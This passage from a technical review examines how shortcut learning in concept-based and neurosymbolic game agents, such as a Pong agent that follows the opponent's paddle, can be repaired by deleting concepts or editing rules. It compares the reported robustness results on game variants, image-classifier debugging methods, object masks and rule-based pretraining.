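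If the guess is right, the fault would be hard to repair with this method. The two-way translation covers the rules that combine invented predicates, but not the predicates themselves. An editor can write "go forward if a2 and not a1" and convert it into weights. Changing a2 to mean "the square ahead is free" would require changing the encoder, which is an ordinary neural network. The editor could only look for another combination of the existing predicates that gives the right answer.

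### When a neural part can still choose the action

Many systems combine rules with a neural policy because rules alone often miss details that matter for a high score. In these systems, the effect of editing a rule depends on how much the rules influence the final action.

BlendRL, another system from TU Darmstadt, runs a neural policy and a logic policy side by side and mixes their action probabilities:

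π(a | s) = b(s) · π_neural(a | s) + (1 − b(s)) · π_logic(a | s).

Here b(s) is the weight on the neural policy in state s. If an editor changes the rules so that they never choose a certain action in that state, the agent still takes it with probability b(s) times the probability the neural policy gives it. For example, if b(s) is 0.3 and the neural policy always chooses the action, the agent takes it 30% of the time. The edit guarantees only that the action's probability is at most b(s). If b(s) is learned and training continues after the edit, this limit may rise, because training may increase b(s) wherever the shortcut earns more reward.

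Some hybrids use rules only to guide training. In Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, the rules come from small, easy versions of a task and help a network learn harder ones. One of their two methods multiplies the probability of each action that the rules recommend by

1 + λ · ε,

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The confidence λ is at most 1, and ε shrinks as training proceeds. With both at 1, the factor is 2. If the network gives a recommended action a probability of 10% and another action 90%, the rule raises the first to only about 18%.

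In the main experiments, ε falls to 0, after which the network acts alone and editing the rules has no effect. An editor would have to retrain the agent with the new rules, and the network could still return to the shortcut once their influence faded, because the shortcut earns full reward in the training game. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) also reduces the influence of the rules over time. Both methods are meant to tolerate inaccurate rules, so the agent can learn to ignore a corrected rule as well as a bad one.

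Other systems give the rules priority. The web article *Rules, Exceptions, and Exploration* describes an agent called EXPLORER that uses its neural part only if the rules fail to provide a good action. Rewriting a rule in such a system directly changes what the agent does. Deleting a rule may leave the neural part to choose the action in the states that rule covered, and the neural part could have learned the same shortcut. An editor should therefore replace a faulty rule instead of just removing it.

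Shielding, in which rules can forbid an action outright, gives the strongest guarantee. Murari and colleagues avoid it in their second method because it would stop the agent from exploring some of its options. A shield also limits only what the agent does, and only in the states it covers. In Pong, a rule could forbid the paddle from moving away from the ball just before it arrives. The neural part could still follow the opponent for the rest of the rally, and the paddle might then be too far from the ball for the rule to help.

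## When a shortcut survives the deletion

Deleting a concept is supposed to force the agent to use the intended cue. This is a stronger claim than that the agent still plays well. Delfosse and colleagues make it for Pong without setting out the argument behind it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The policy receives nothing except the listed concepts.
2. The policy cannot recompute the deleted concept from the ones that remain.
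3. Each remaining concept measures what its name says.
4. The intended cue is among the remaining concepts, and the agent can learn to use it.

Good play after the deletion shows that the agent is using the intended cue only if no other proxy is left on the list. In Pong we can check this by elimination. Once the opponent is gone, the only moving objects are the ball and the agent's own paddle, and the paddle's position alone is not enough to determine where to move it. The pruned agent must therefore be using information about the ball to get its high return. In games with dozens of objects, the person doing the repair has no such quick check.

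### Information that bypasses the list

Anyone can confirm from a SCoBot's code that the action selector receives only the listed concepts. Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier concept-based agent with an optional layer that passes unnamed information to the action selector. They left such a layer out of SCoBots to keep the policy understandable.

In other designs, a shortcut survives the deletion. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial datasets in *Measuring What Matters* to find out why concept bottlenecks fail. In one dataset, a model must classify pictures of fictional robots into two types. The researchers know the true rule, which depends on body parts such as the shape of the feet. They tested a model that represents each concept by a string of learned numbers instead of a single value. Its concept list covered only six of the ten foot types, so for robots with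 the other four, no listed concept could express whether the feet were pointy or flat. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers for those robots could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy.

The model made little use of this information. A classifier trained on the familiar foot types and applied to the unfamiliar ones was only 30% to 90% accurate, so the information was present in a form the model had not learned to use. An agent that retrains after a deletion has millions of frames in which to learn to use it. If its design has a channel like this, deleting a concept by name may leave the same information available through other concepts. The problem is more obvious in a hybrid policy whose neural part sees the whole screen.

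### How a deleted distance comes back

Suppose someone repairs the Pong agent by deleting the vertical distance between the two paddles, and also withholds the raw heights, so that the action selector receives only distances between objects. Let p, b and e be the heights of the player, the ball and the enemy, and let the signed distance from one object to another be the second height minus the first. Then

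e − p = (b − p) + (e − b).

The distance from player to enemy is the distance from player to ball plus the distance from ball to enemy. If the player is at 100, the ball at 80 and the enemy at 76, the two remaining distances are −20 and −4, and their sum, −24, is the deleted player-to-enemy distance. A neural action selector can compute this sum with just one hidden unit that weights the two inputs equally.

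Other functions in the SCoBot's set also provide information about the deleted distance. The midpoint between the paddles has height m = (p + e) / 2, so any policy that still receives its own height p can compute the deleted distance as 2 · (m − p). The horizontal gap between the paddles never changes in ordinary Pong, so the straight-line distance between them determines the size of the vertical gap, but not its direction.

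The smaller deletion might still let some of the old behavior return, even though an ordinary decision tree cannot add two numbers and would need many splits to approximate the sum. The SCoBot's tree imitates a neural oracle that can do the addition, and an approximation might be enough. A tree with oblique tests can recover the distance exactly if the list stores both distances from the ball, since (e − b) − (p − b) = e − p.

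Removing the whole enemy object closes all these routes, because every remaining concept then depends only on p and b, not on e. The policy can still estimate the enemy's height, because the enemy follows the ball, but only from the ball. An agent that lined up with this estimate would in effect be following the ball. It would behave correctly even in LazyEnemy, since the estimate would keep moving with the ball while the real enemy stood still. The premise about recomputing can therefore be weakened to require only that the policy have no way to recover the deleted concept except through the intended cue.

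A user can test whether the deletion is complete by taking a recorded state, changing only the enemy's position in the object list, and recomputing the policy's inputs. If any input changes, the deletion is incomplete. The check takes seconds and would catch the distances, the midpoint and any function that a user had added and forgotten.

### Concepts that carry extra information

So far we have assumed that each concept's name accurately describes what it measures. This is reasonable in the Pong experiments, where fixed formulas compute the relations from nearly exact positions. When a neural network has to recognise the concepts, a name can mislead in two ways.

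A shortcut can survive the deletion of a concept through concept leakage, where another concept's value carries information about something else. Suppose a detector for "has knees" outputs a probability of 0.30 for robots with flat feet and 0.40 for robots with pointy feet. Both values mean "no knees", but the next stage of the model can use the difference to distinguish the two foot shapes.

Skirzyński and colleagues found a simple way to expose this. When a vision-language model had labelled the training concepts automatically, a standard concept bottleneck classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. Correcting all its uncertain concepts lowered accuracy to 53.6%. With the concepts of the true rule, the same kind of correction raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. The researchers then rounded each model's concept probabilities to yes or no. This changed none of the models' answers about the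 concepts, but accuracy in the models with automatic labels fell by about as much as it had after the corrections. Those models had been relying on the exact probabilities.

A similar leak in Pong would let the policy keep using the opponent's position after the opponent is deleted. A learned extractor could output the ball's height as 80.0 when the opponent is in the upper half of the court and 80.3 when it is in the lower half. A person reading the policy would see only a test on the ball. If the return dropped when the policy played again with heights rounded to whole pixels, that would expose the leak, but this check would miss a leak larger than a pixel.

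In a SCoBot, the designer trains the object extractor separately from the policy, so training doesn't reward the extractor for encoding the opponent's position in its estimate of the ball's position. We can therefore expect less leakage, but some may remain because the extractor's ordinary errors can also depend on where the opponent is.

### Right rules, wrong symbols

A concept's name can also be entirely wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a neural network recognises concepts and logical rules turn them into an answer. Such a model takes a reasoning shortcut when it gives accurate answers that obey the rules but attaches the wrong meaning to its concepts.

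The main example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The training data contain the correct action for each image but not the correct concepts. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa will still stop whenever it should, and only then, since the rule treats the two alike. More data of the same kind would not help, because the network already chooses the right action for every possible image. The confusion does harm once the rule changes. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

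Deleting a concept can leave a shortcut in place if the network has mislabeled its concepts. A Pong agent's network might have to learn from the return alone which height to report as "ball" and which as "opponent". The two heights are nearly equal in ordinary play, so the network could swap them with little or no loss of return. If it did, a person who deleted "opponent" would remove the ball's height and leave the opponent's height under the name "ball". The retrained agent could still score well in the original game by following the opponent, as the unrepaired agents did, and its tree would look sound.

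Marconato and colleagues describe reasoning shortcuts as underexplored in reinforcement learning. In the main study they discuss, an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before it goes to a door, while avoiding lava. The agent knows the structure of the task but has to learn from reward which image shows which object. Since it can reach the pickaxe and the gem in either order, it can swap their names and still get the same reward. An algorithm that searches task descriptions for such ambiguities found an extremely high number of them in commonly used tasks. In a single task, these shortcuts did not harm learning, because they only renamed concepts and never merged two into one. They can cause harm when another task reuses the concepts.

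A high return is therefore no evidence that the concepts are named correctly. The agent can perform just as well with the wrong names, but they mislead the person repairing it, who uses the names to choose which concepts to delete.

The original Pong shortcut was the reverse of this, a wrong rule applied to correct concepts. When a model has to learn both its concepts and its rules, Marconato and colleagues call errors in either or both a joint reasoning shortcut. They note that labelling the concepts can make them accurate while the model still learns a wrong rule, which fits what happened in Pong.

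Labels are still the most direct protection against wrong names, and in Atari games they are easy to get because software can read every object's true position from memory. Without labels, a designer can train several networks and compare their concepts. If only one assignment of meanings fits the task, all networks that solve it perfectly must agree about the concepts, so disagreement is a warning that some of the concepts may be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the networks may all have made the same mistake.

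### When the intended cue is missing

If the concept list lacks the intended cue, retraining cannot make the agent use it. In the robot experiments of Skirzyński and colleagues, 40% of the test robots had a foot type that was missing from the concept list. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard concept bottleneck classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When the list contained the general concept of foot shape instead, the figures were 91% and 93%. With the incomplete list, all three of the more flexible designs remained less accurate than an ordinary neural network, even after perfect corrections.

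If a deletion leaves another proxy on the list, the policy may score well, giving people no reason to look further. A missing cue is usually easier to notice because performance falls and people start looking for the reason.

### Removing concepts and retraining image classifiers

The most direct evidence comes from image classification. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, argue that removing concepts alone is not enough, because the remaining concepts may partly encode what the removed ones did, and a model that depended heavily on the removed concepts may perform poorly without them. In their repair, a person first marks the concepts the model should not use, and the researchers remove them. A method called CBDebug then retrains the model, using the person's choices to decide which training images should count most.

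The tests used datasets with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. In MetaShift, it must tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. One type of model, PIP-Net, learns 100 to 200 concepts as image patches. The other, Post-hoc CBM, uses roughly 10 to 30 concepts expressed in words, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "lake". Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task.

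CBDebug turns those marks into a training signal as follows:

1. For every training image, record how strongly each marked concept is active.
2. Pair these values with the image's correct label. Make a second set of pairs in which the labels are shuffled, so that background and label are unrelated.
3. Train a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a given pair comes from the shuffled set, and give the image the weight η / (1 − η).
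4. Alter some of the low-weight images by pasting or blending in a marked concept, such as bamboo behind a waterbird, and keep the label unchanged.
5. Retrain the model on the weighted and altered images.

The weight is large for combinations of background and label that are rare in the data but would be common if the two were unrelated. The 4,795 training images of Waterbirds include 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 on land. With one student's choices, the average weight was 0.6 for waterbirds on water and 7.1 for those on land. Weighting raises the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 39% of their class, but lowers the share of landbirds on land only from 95% to about 88%. The background still predicts the label, though much less than before. Full independence would need a weight of nearly 15 for waterbirds on land. The method probably falls short because it uses only the activity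 of the concepts that the student marked, not the background itself.

The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the combination of label and background it handles worst. A model that relies on the background does badly on images of waterbirds on land, so measuring worst-group accuracy exposes the shortcut, much as testing on a variant of a game does. The table gives the averages in per cent.

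| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 | – | – |
| CBDebug, weights only | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug, altered images only | 75.5 | 55.6 | 25.9 | 86.3 |
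| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

ProtoPDebug is an earlier method that penalises the model for responding to examples of the unwanted patches. Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because the model had so few concepts left to predict from. Ordinary retraining, the method used in the Pong repair, recovered most of the lost accuracy but clearly improved on the original model in only one of the four cases. CBDebug improved on the original in all four. Results for Post-hoc CBM vary widely, with a spread of 16 points for CBDebug on Waterbirds, so CBDebug's apparent loss to the weights-only version there is weak evidence that it performs worse.

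The researchers also used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to mark the concepts for Post-hoc CBM, which allowed them to add two datasets. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On a set of skin lesion images, the score rose from 39.3 to 58.0, only a little above the 50 that guessing gives.

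Ordinary retraining did so little because the model exchanged one proxy for another, as the lists of its most important concepts show. The original Waterbirds model recognised waterbirds partly by "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After the students removed such concepts and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "water" appeared among its top concepts. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". In MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The students saw only the concepts that the model was using, so they probably never had a chance to reject the replacements.

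For each trained model, two students separately chose which concepts to reject. The students agreed on 97.9% of their choices in Waterbirds and 82.4% in MetaShift when the concepts were image patches, but only 51.4% and 44.8% when the concepts were expressed in words.

### What carries over to game agents

These models label still images rather than play games. The finding that applies most directly to game-playing agents is that a learner that loses one proxy tends to use the next best, because its training data has not changed. In Pong, ordinary retraining could succeed because no other proxy was left once the opponent was removed. Kohler and colleagues' list of 172 features for Seaquest looks more like the students' bank of words. Someone who repaired a Seaquest agent by deleting the features in its tree would have the same problem as the students, since the tree shows only the features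 currently in use and not those that could replace them. The sensible response is to inspect the tree again after retraining and repeat the deletion if necessary.

In the image study, PIP-Net retrains the part that recognises concepts, so the old background can re-enter a concept with a new appearance. A SCoBot avoids this source of failure because its object extractor and formulas stay fixed while the agent retrains.

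The weighting method is harder to transfer. An image of a waterbird on land has the correct label whatever the background, so giving it more weight helps a classifier learn not to rely on the background. When a tree imitates an oracle, however, the label is the action the oracle would have taken. If the oracle follows the opponent's paddle, its actions are wrong in exactly those states where the paddle and the ball are at very different heights, so giving these states more weight would reinforce the shortcut in the tree. The weights would have to be applied earlier, when the neural agent learns from reward, but that agent seldom meets such states because the two heights almost always agree.

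Altering the data is more promising, because a game can produce new data on demand. A designer could replace the opponent's height with a random number in the agent's input during training, without changing the game itself. The height would then no longer indicate where the ball is, and the agent would have to learn to ignore it. This would remove the concept's information but keep its place on the list. Training in a variant of the game where the opponent moves independently of the ball would go further, because the agent would still receive the opponent's real height and could learn to aim away from it. Both proposals would need to be tested by experiment.

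### When the agent sees badly

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with a simulated detector that missed some objects and misplaced the rest by about 3 pixels. They measured only the agents' scores in the ordinary games, which don't show whether a deletion still works with such a detector.

There is reason to think that noise makes the shortcut more attractive. With perfect detection, the ball's own position is the best possible guide to the ball, and the opponent adds nothing. Now suppose every height has a random error of 3 pixels. The opponent's height typically differs from the ball's by about 4 pixels in ordinary play, so its measured height is off by √(4² + 3²) = 5 pixels as a guide to the ball. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each source by one over its squared error:

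weight on the opponent = (1/25) / (1/9 + 1/25) ≈ 0.26.

Combining the two sources reduces the typical error from 3 pixels to about 2.6. An agent that wants to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels of its paddle can use that improvement. The opponent's paddle is even more useful when the detector misses the ball completely. A noisy agent therefore has good reason to rely on the opponent a little, and removing the opponent from its list takes away useful information. Delfosse and colleagues suggest Kalman filters, which combine each noisy reading with a prediction from earlier ones. A filter that used only the ball's past positions would reduce the error without involving the opponent.

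The simulated errors were also limited to missing and shifted objects, and did not depend on where other objects were. Learned extractors may mistake one object for another, or make errors that depend on the positions of other objects. If an extractor sometimes labels the opponent's paddle as the ball, deleting the opponent removes the paddle only when it is labelled correctly. And because the ball flickers on the Atari screen, a network that has to report the ball's height from the whole image could learn to infer it from the opponent's paddle when the ball is not visible. The "ball" concept would then contain the shortcut, and deleting the opponent from the list would not remove it.

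Labels taken from ordinary games would hardly reveal this, since a guess based on the paddle is close to the right answer almost all the time. Marconato and colleagues point out that, in general, labels exclude every misreading only if they cover all the combinations of concepts. For Pong, the labels would have to include frames in which the ball and the opponent are far apart, which LazyEnemy could supply. They also recommend processing each object separately where possible. A network that sees only a small patch around the ball cannot use the opponent's position.

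According to Delfosse and colleagues, an agent performs worse when a learned extractor replaces the memory readings at test time. A later paper, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, improved performance by training agents with such an extractor from the start, and is the closest the SCoBot approach has come to playing from the screen alone. A good score with a learned extractor shows that its positions are accurate enough to play with, but not that they are independent of the opponent. Testing for independence would require freezing or moving the opponent's paddle in the image while the ball stays where it is, and checking whether the ball's reported position changes.

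A poor concept detector can also make a harmful deletion look like an improvement. In the robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues, whether a robot has knees helps determine its type, but the detector for knees did no better than chance. The researchers forced the concept's weight to zero, which has the same effect as deleting it, and the model became more accurate because it no longer used the useless detector. When they then corrected every concept by hand, the original model gained about 8 points and the restricted one only 1 or 2, so the restricted model ended up less accurate. A designer who deleted a useful but badly detected concept from a game agent would similarly see no loss until someone installed a better detector.

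## How much performance and robustness a repair restores

A repair can raise an agent's score in one test and lower it in another, so judging it takes at least four scores. The agent is scored before and after the repair, both in the original game and in a variant where the shortcut fails. Comparing these scores shows what percentage the agent lost in the original game and what percentage it gained in the variant.

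### Two shares and a question they leave open

Let S be an agent's score in the original game and V its score in the variant. R_S and R_V are the scores of random play in the two games. The share of the original performance that the repaired agent keeps is

kept = (S_after − R_S) / (S_before − R_S).

The share of the loss on the variant that the repair wins back is

recovered = (V_after − V_before) / [(S_before − R_S) − (V_before − R_V)].

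The second formula divides by the loss, which is the unrepaired agent's margin over random play in the original game minus its margin in the variant. Without the random scores, the percentages would depend on where zero falls on each game's scoring scale. In Pong, random play scores about −20.7 and a perfect score is 21, so an agent that scores 0 is about halfway between the two.

The following example uses invented numbers.

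| | Original game | Variant | Kept | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 20 | 10 | – | – |
| Before the repair | 120 | 30 | – | – |
| After repair A | 118 | 34 | 98% | 5% |
| After repair B | 70 | 90 | 50% | 75% |

The unrepaired agent scores 100 points above random play in the original game but only 20 above it in the variant, a loss of 80 points. Repair A barely lowers the agent's score in the original game but recovers only 4 of those 80 points. Repair B recovers 60 but halves the agent's margin over random play in the original game. Anyone who tested only the original game would choose A, even though it repairs very little of the loss in the variant.

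The second share can exceed 100% if the variant is easier than the original game. LazyEnemy is the Pong variant in which the opponent stands still after its shot. A neural agent trained on LazyEnemy scored 18.1 in it, while the agent trained on the original game scored 16.0 in the original and −12.6 in LazyEnemy. A repair that reached 18.1 in LazyEnemy would therefore recover 30.7 points after a loss of 28.6, or 107%. The share is also unreliable when the loss is small, because a few lucky points can look like a complete recovery.

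Neither share shows whether the agent now acts on the intended cue. It could do well on both by switching to another proxy that the variant leaves intact, as the image classifiers did when they replaced "lake" with "water". A more direct test is to take recorded Pong states in which the ball is approaching, move only the ball in the agent's input, and count how often its action changes, then repeat this with only the opponent moved. An agent that uses the intended cue should respond to the ball and hardly at all to the opponent.

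### The published repairs side by side

The table lists the main repairs and edits described so far. "Chart only" means the result was published as a chart without printed values. A dash means the edit adapted the policy to a new task, so the original score was no longer the aim.

| Policy and game | Edit | Retrained? | Removes a shortcut? | Original score after the edit | Result on variant or goal | Seeds |
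|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBot, Pong | Delete the opponent | Yes | Yes | 17.5 | Chart only | 3 |
| Tree program, Pong | Replace the opponent's height with the ball's | No | Yes | Chart only | Chart only | One program |
| SCoBot, Kangaroo | Add a reward for progress | Yes | No | 4,050 | 100% of levels completed | 3 |
| SCoBot, Skiing | Add a reward for position and speed | Yes | No | −6,530 | None | 3 |
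| Tree program, Seaquest | Insert a rule | No | No | None in the text | Diver saved in 98.5% of cases | One program |
| Logic policy, 3Fishes-C | Replace a condition | No | No | – | 3.26 | One policy |
| Logic policy, Door Corridor-T | Rewrite the rules | No | No | – | 8 steps | One policy |

Only the two Pong repairs remove a shortcut in the strict sense. The share of performance kept can be calculated for one of them, the SCoBot that Delfosse and colleagues retrained without the opponent, and is (17.5 + 20.7) / (17.2 + 20.7), or about 101%. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across the three training runs, its standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the deletion may have lowered or raised performance by a few per cent.

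It is not possible to calculate exactly how much of the lost performance either repair recovers. For the SCoBot, the written claim of success is for the NoEnemy variant, which the pruned agent passes by construction. Kohler and colleagues claim success on LazyEnemy for their edited program, which is better evidence, but it comes from a single program and a chart.

The formulas work poorly for reward repairs. In Kangaroo, the guided SCoBot keeps 147% of the unguided agent's margin because climbing scored more than that agent's fighting. In Skiing, the unguided agent did worse than random play, so the denominator is negative and the share is −179%, although the repair clearly helped.

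### Agents and people on the same variants

The largest set of variant scores comes from Blüml and colleagues, whose 2025 study tested trained agents on 17 Atari games and about 30 variants. Six agents were neural networks that play from the screen. DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 learn to estimate the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. The study also tested six kinds of agent, including SCoBots, that receive information about objects. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, spread over three seeds, without training on the variants.

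To combine the games, the authors used human-normalized scores, with professional game testers as the human reference. They then averaged the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme runs could not dominate. For single games they used the performance change,

change = [(V − R_V) − (S − R_S)] / |S − R_S|.

A change of −100% means the agent has fallen to the level of random play. The formula describes one agent, so it cannot measure what a repair achieved. In the invented example, a repaired agent might score 40 points in the original game and 30 in the variant. Both scores are 20 above random play, so the change would be 0%, even though the agent would have kept only 20% of its original margin and recovered nothing.

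To check that the variants were no harder than the originals, the authors recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version as a test and then a variant, for 15 minutes each. Of the 160 people who finished, the authors excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, which left 128, or eight or nine per game. Participants were 33 years old on average and earned £7, plus up to £3 for good scores.

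People improved on the variants of 13 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changes the maze. The authors suspect fatigue in Ms. Pac-Man, since most players' scores were already falling before the variant. Everyone played the variant last, so practice may explain part of the improvement in the other games.

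The screen-based agents lost much of their score on most variants. IMPALA was the most robust and scored above the professional testers on average across the variants, but it lost more than half of its margin over random play in 10 of the 15 games. The following table gives the scores for Pong and the change calculated from them.

| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
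| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| Participants | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six agents collapsed, so the Pong shortcut is not limited to PPO, the algorithm used to train the SCoBots. The exception, IMPALA, lost only 3 points without any editing, though it was a weaker player to begin with. IMPALA differs from the other agents in both its algorithm and its network, so it is unclear from this comparison which of the two protected it.

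The measured 55% human improvement on Pong is only 3 points. The percentage is large because participants scored only about 5 points above random play in the original game, which also left their scores little room to fall. With so few players, the two scores are too uncertain to establish that people improved, but they do support the narrower claim that LazyEnemy is not harder for people.

Some of the other variants test something other than a shortcut. Removing the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo cut PPO's score from 13,525 points to 0, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. Removing the enemies from Seaquest cut PPO's score from 1,836 to 0, while people's scores rose from 2,626 to 12,192. Agents in these two games earn their points by fighting, so they have no other way to score when there is nothing to fight. The drop therefore probably reflects the games' ill-defined rewards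 rather than a misleading cue.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. The screen-based agents lost more, while the participants mostly improved. The result is weak evidence for concept-based repairs, because the study used SCoBots supplied by their developers and its description of them does not mention whether anyone had pruned their concepts. Their advantage may come entirely from playing with object positions instead of pixels. The discussion of the results also does not single out how the SCoBots did on LazyEnemy.

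### Showing the agent only the objects

Object masks can make shortcuts less likely without writing a readable policy. The agent still plays from an image, but software first blanks out everything except the objects. A binary mask shows only where the objects are, without their colours. Nobody has to decide which object is misleading, and in Pong the opponent's paddle stays visible.

The table compares a PPO agent that saw the ordinary screen with two PPO agents that saw masks. Its figures, calculated from the scores that Blüml and colleagues give, show how much of its own margin over random play each agent kept on the variant.

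| Variant | Ordinary screen | Object mask | Binary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2% | 85% | 100% |
| Breakout, player and ball coloured red | 1% | 46% | 99% |
| River Raid, colours changed | −8% | 96% | 99% |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 15% | 84% | 82% |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 23% | −2% | −2% |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 1% | 2% | −2% |
| Boxing, players' positions switched | 57% | −58% | −70% |

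The masks worked very well against changes of colour, as expected, since the masked input contains little or no colour. They usually failed when the variant changed how objects move or where they start. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the masked agents never got across when all the cars were stopped. They may have learned to time each step by the movement of the cars.

Switching the boxers' positions hurt the masked agents much more than the agent with the ordinary screen. At least for the binary mask, this is probably because the mask turns both boxers into similar shapes. The agent can then identify its own boxer only by position, so after the switch it may act as if it controlled the other one. If so, removing colour made the agent rely more on position, which was a reliable cue only because each boxer always started on the same side. Deleting a concept can likewise lead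 an agent to substitute one cue for another.

LazyEnemy is the only change in movement for which we can fill in both formulas, if we treat the ordinary PPO agent as the agent before repair and the one with the object mask as the agent after it. Both agents score 18 in the original game, so the share kept is 100%. In the variant, the score rises from −15 to 12, which recovers 27 of the 33 lost points, or 82%. The binary mask also recovers 82%. These figures are better documented than those for either Pong edit, and the agents achieved them with the opponent still in view.

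It is unclear why the masks help in Pong. With the background removed, the ball is one of very few things left in the image, which may make it easier for the network to learn to use the ball. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SCoBots also received the ball's position without any background and still learned the shortcut. Moving the ball and the opponent separately, as in the direct test described above, would show whether the masked agents follow the ball or only rely less on the opponent.

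The masks did not lower scores in Pong, but in some other games the masked agents started from much lower scores. In River Raid, both masked agents scored just under 8,000, compared with about 16,000 for the agent with the ordinary screen. The masks may not be the cause, because the binary-mask agents had trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

### Teaching with rules and then removing them

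Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, use readable rules as a temporary teacher. An option is a skill that the agent learns in advance, such as climbing up or using a hammer. The method, called H²RL, has three steps:

1. Train a separate policy for each option, using altered versions of the game, and then freeze it.
2. Let rules choose an option from the list of objects, while a neural network chooses an action from the screen. A gate mixes the two sets of action probabilities, as in BlendRL, and the gate and the network train together.
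3. Discard the rules and train the network alone on the ordinary game.

For DQN and C51, which can learn from recorded play, the rules first play the game and the network then trains on the recordings.

In Kangaroo, the authors recorded how often each agent reached the upper floors, across 5 seeds with 6 runs each. The table also gives the average return.

| Agent | Reached floor 2 | Reached floor 4 | Return |
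|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 0% | 14,592 |
| DQN | 0% | 0% | 14,822 |
| Rules and options alone | 100% | 30% | 2,238 |
| PPO combined with the rules | 100% | 50% | 5,351 |
| DQN pretrained with the rules | 100% | 100% | 114,665 |

The ordinary agents scored well by punching monkeys in a corner but never left the ground floor. Combining PPO with the rules made the agent climb but cut its return by more than half. The pretrained DQN agent did far better than the rules used to pretrain it. In this setup, the game restarts at the first level after the player reaches the joey, so an agent that climbs reliably can repeatedly collect the reward for climbing.

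The PPO network also recovered its score in the third step. After the second step, its return without the rules was only 2,754, about 19% of what the ordinary PPO agent earned. After further training alone, it reached 131,842, about nine times the ordinary agent's return. Someone who had measured only the return after the second step might have abandoned the method too early. The success rates for the floors come from before the third step, but the high final return suggests that the agent continued to climb.

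Ye and colleagues also gave a PPO agent the list of objects along with the screen, but no rules. It scored 14,247 and never reached the third floor. The object list did not change the agent's goal, which supports the view that the Kangaroo problem comes from the reward.

The approach depends on the quality of the rules and options. In Seaquest, all three pretrained networks scored lower than their ordinary counterparts before any further training, and the authors suspect that the rules or options were poorly chosen. A person must also write the rules and decide which skills to teach, which takes about as much understanding of the game as editing a policy. If the third step introduces a shortcut, the finished network has no readable line that a person could edit to remove it.

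These experiments covered Seaquest, Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, where the main difficulty is a reward that leads the agent away from the intended goal. They did not include Pong, and they tested the agents in the ordinary games rather than on variants that break a particular correlation. They therefore don't show whether pretraining would prevent an agent from following the opponent's paddle. Pretraining might do so if one of the options were "move to the ball's height", but the network could return to the shortcut afterwards, as with other rules that only guide training.

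Neither study compares its method with an edited policy on the same variant. Blüml and colleagues tested masked agents and SCoBots on the same games but did not identify any SCoBot as repaired. Ye and colleagues' comparison agents included logic policies, but none that a person had corrected. A fair comparison in Pong would need few resources. It would test a pruned SCoBot, an edited tree program, a masked agent and a pretrained agent on LazyEnemy, use the same number of seeds for each, and publish the scores.

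### What success on one variant shows about others

If the pruned SCoBot recovered all of its loss on LazyEnemy, that would show that the link between the opponent's height and the ball's no longer matters much to its score. The agent could still rely on other shortcuts, because LazyEnemy leaves every other regularity of Pong in place. For example, the ball still travels in straight lines between bounces and the paddles stay in their usual columns, so depending on either regularity would not lower an agent's score in LazyEnemy.

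An agent's score on one variant of a game predicts little about its score on another, so testing on a single variant can make a fragile agent look robust. In Boxing, IMPALA scored 94 in the original game and 94 with the boxers' positions switched, but −3 when the player was coloured red. The agent with the object mask scored 80 with the red player but −53 with the positions switched.

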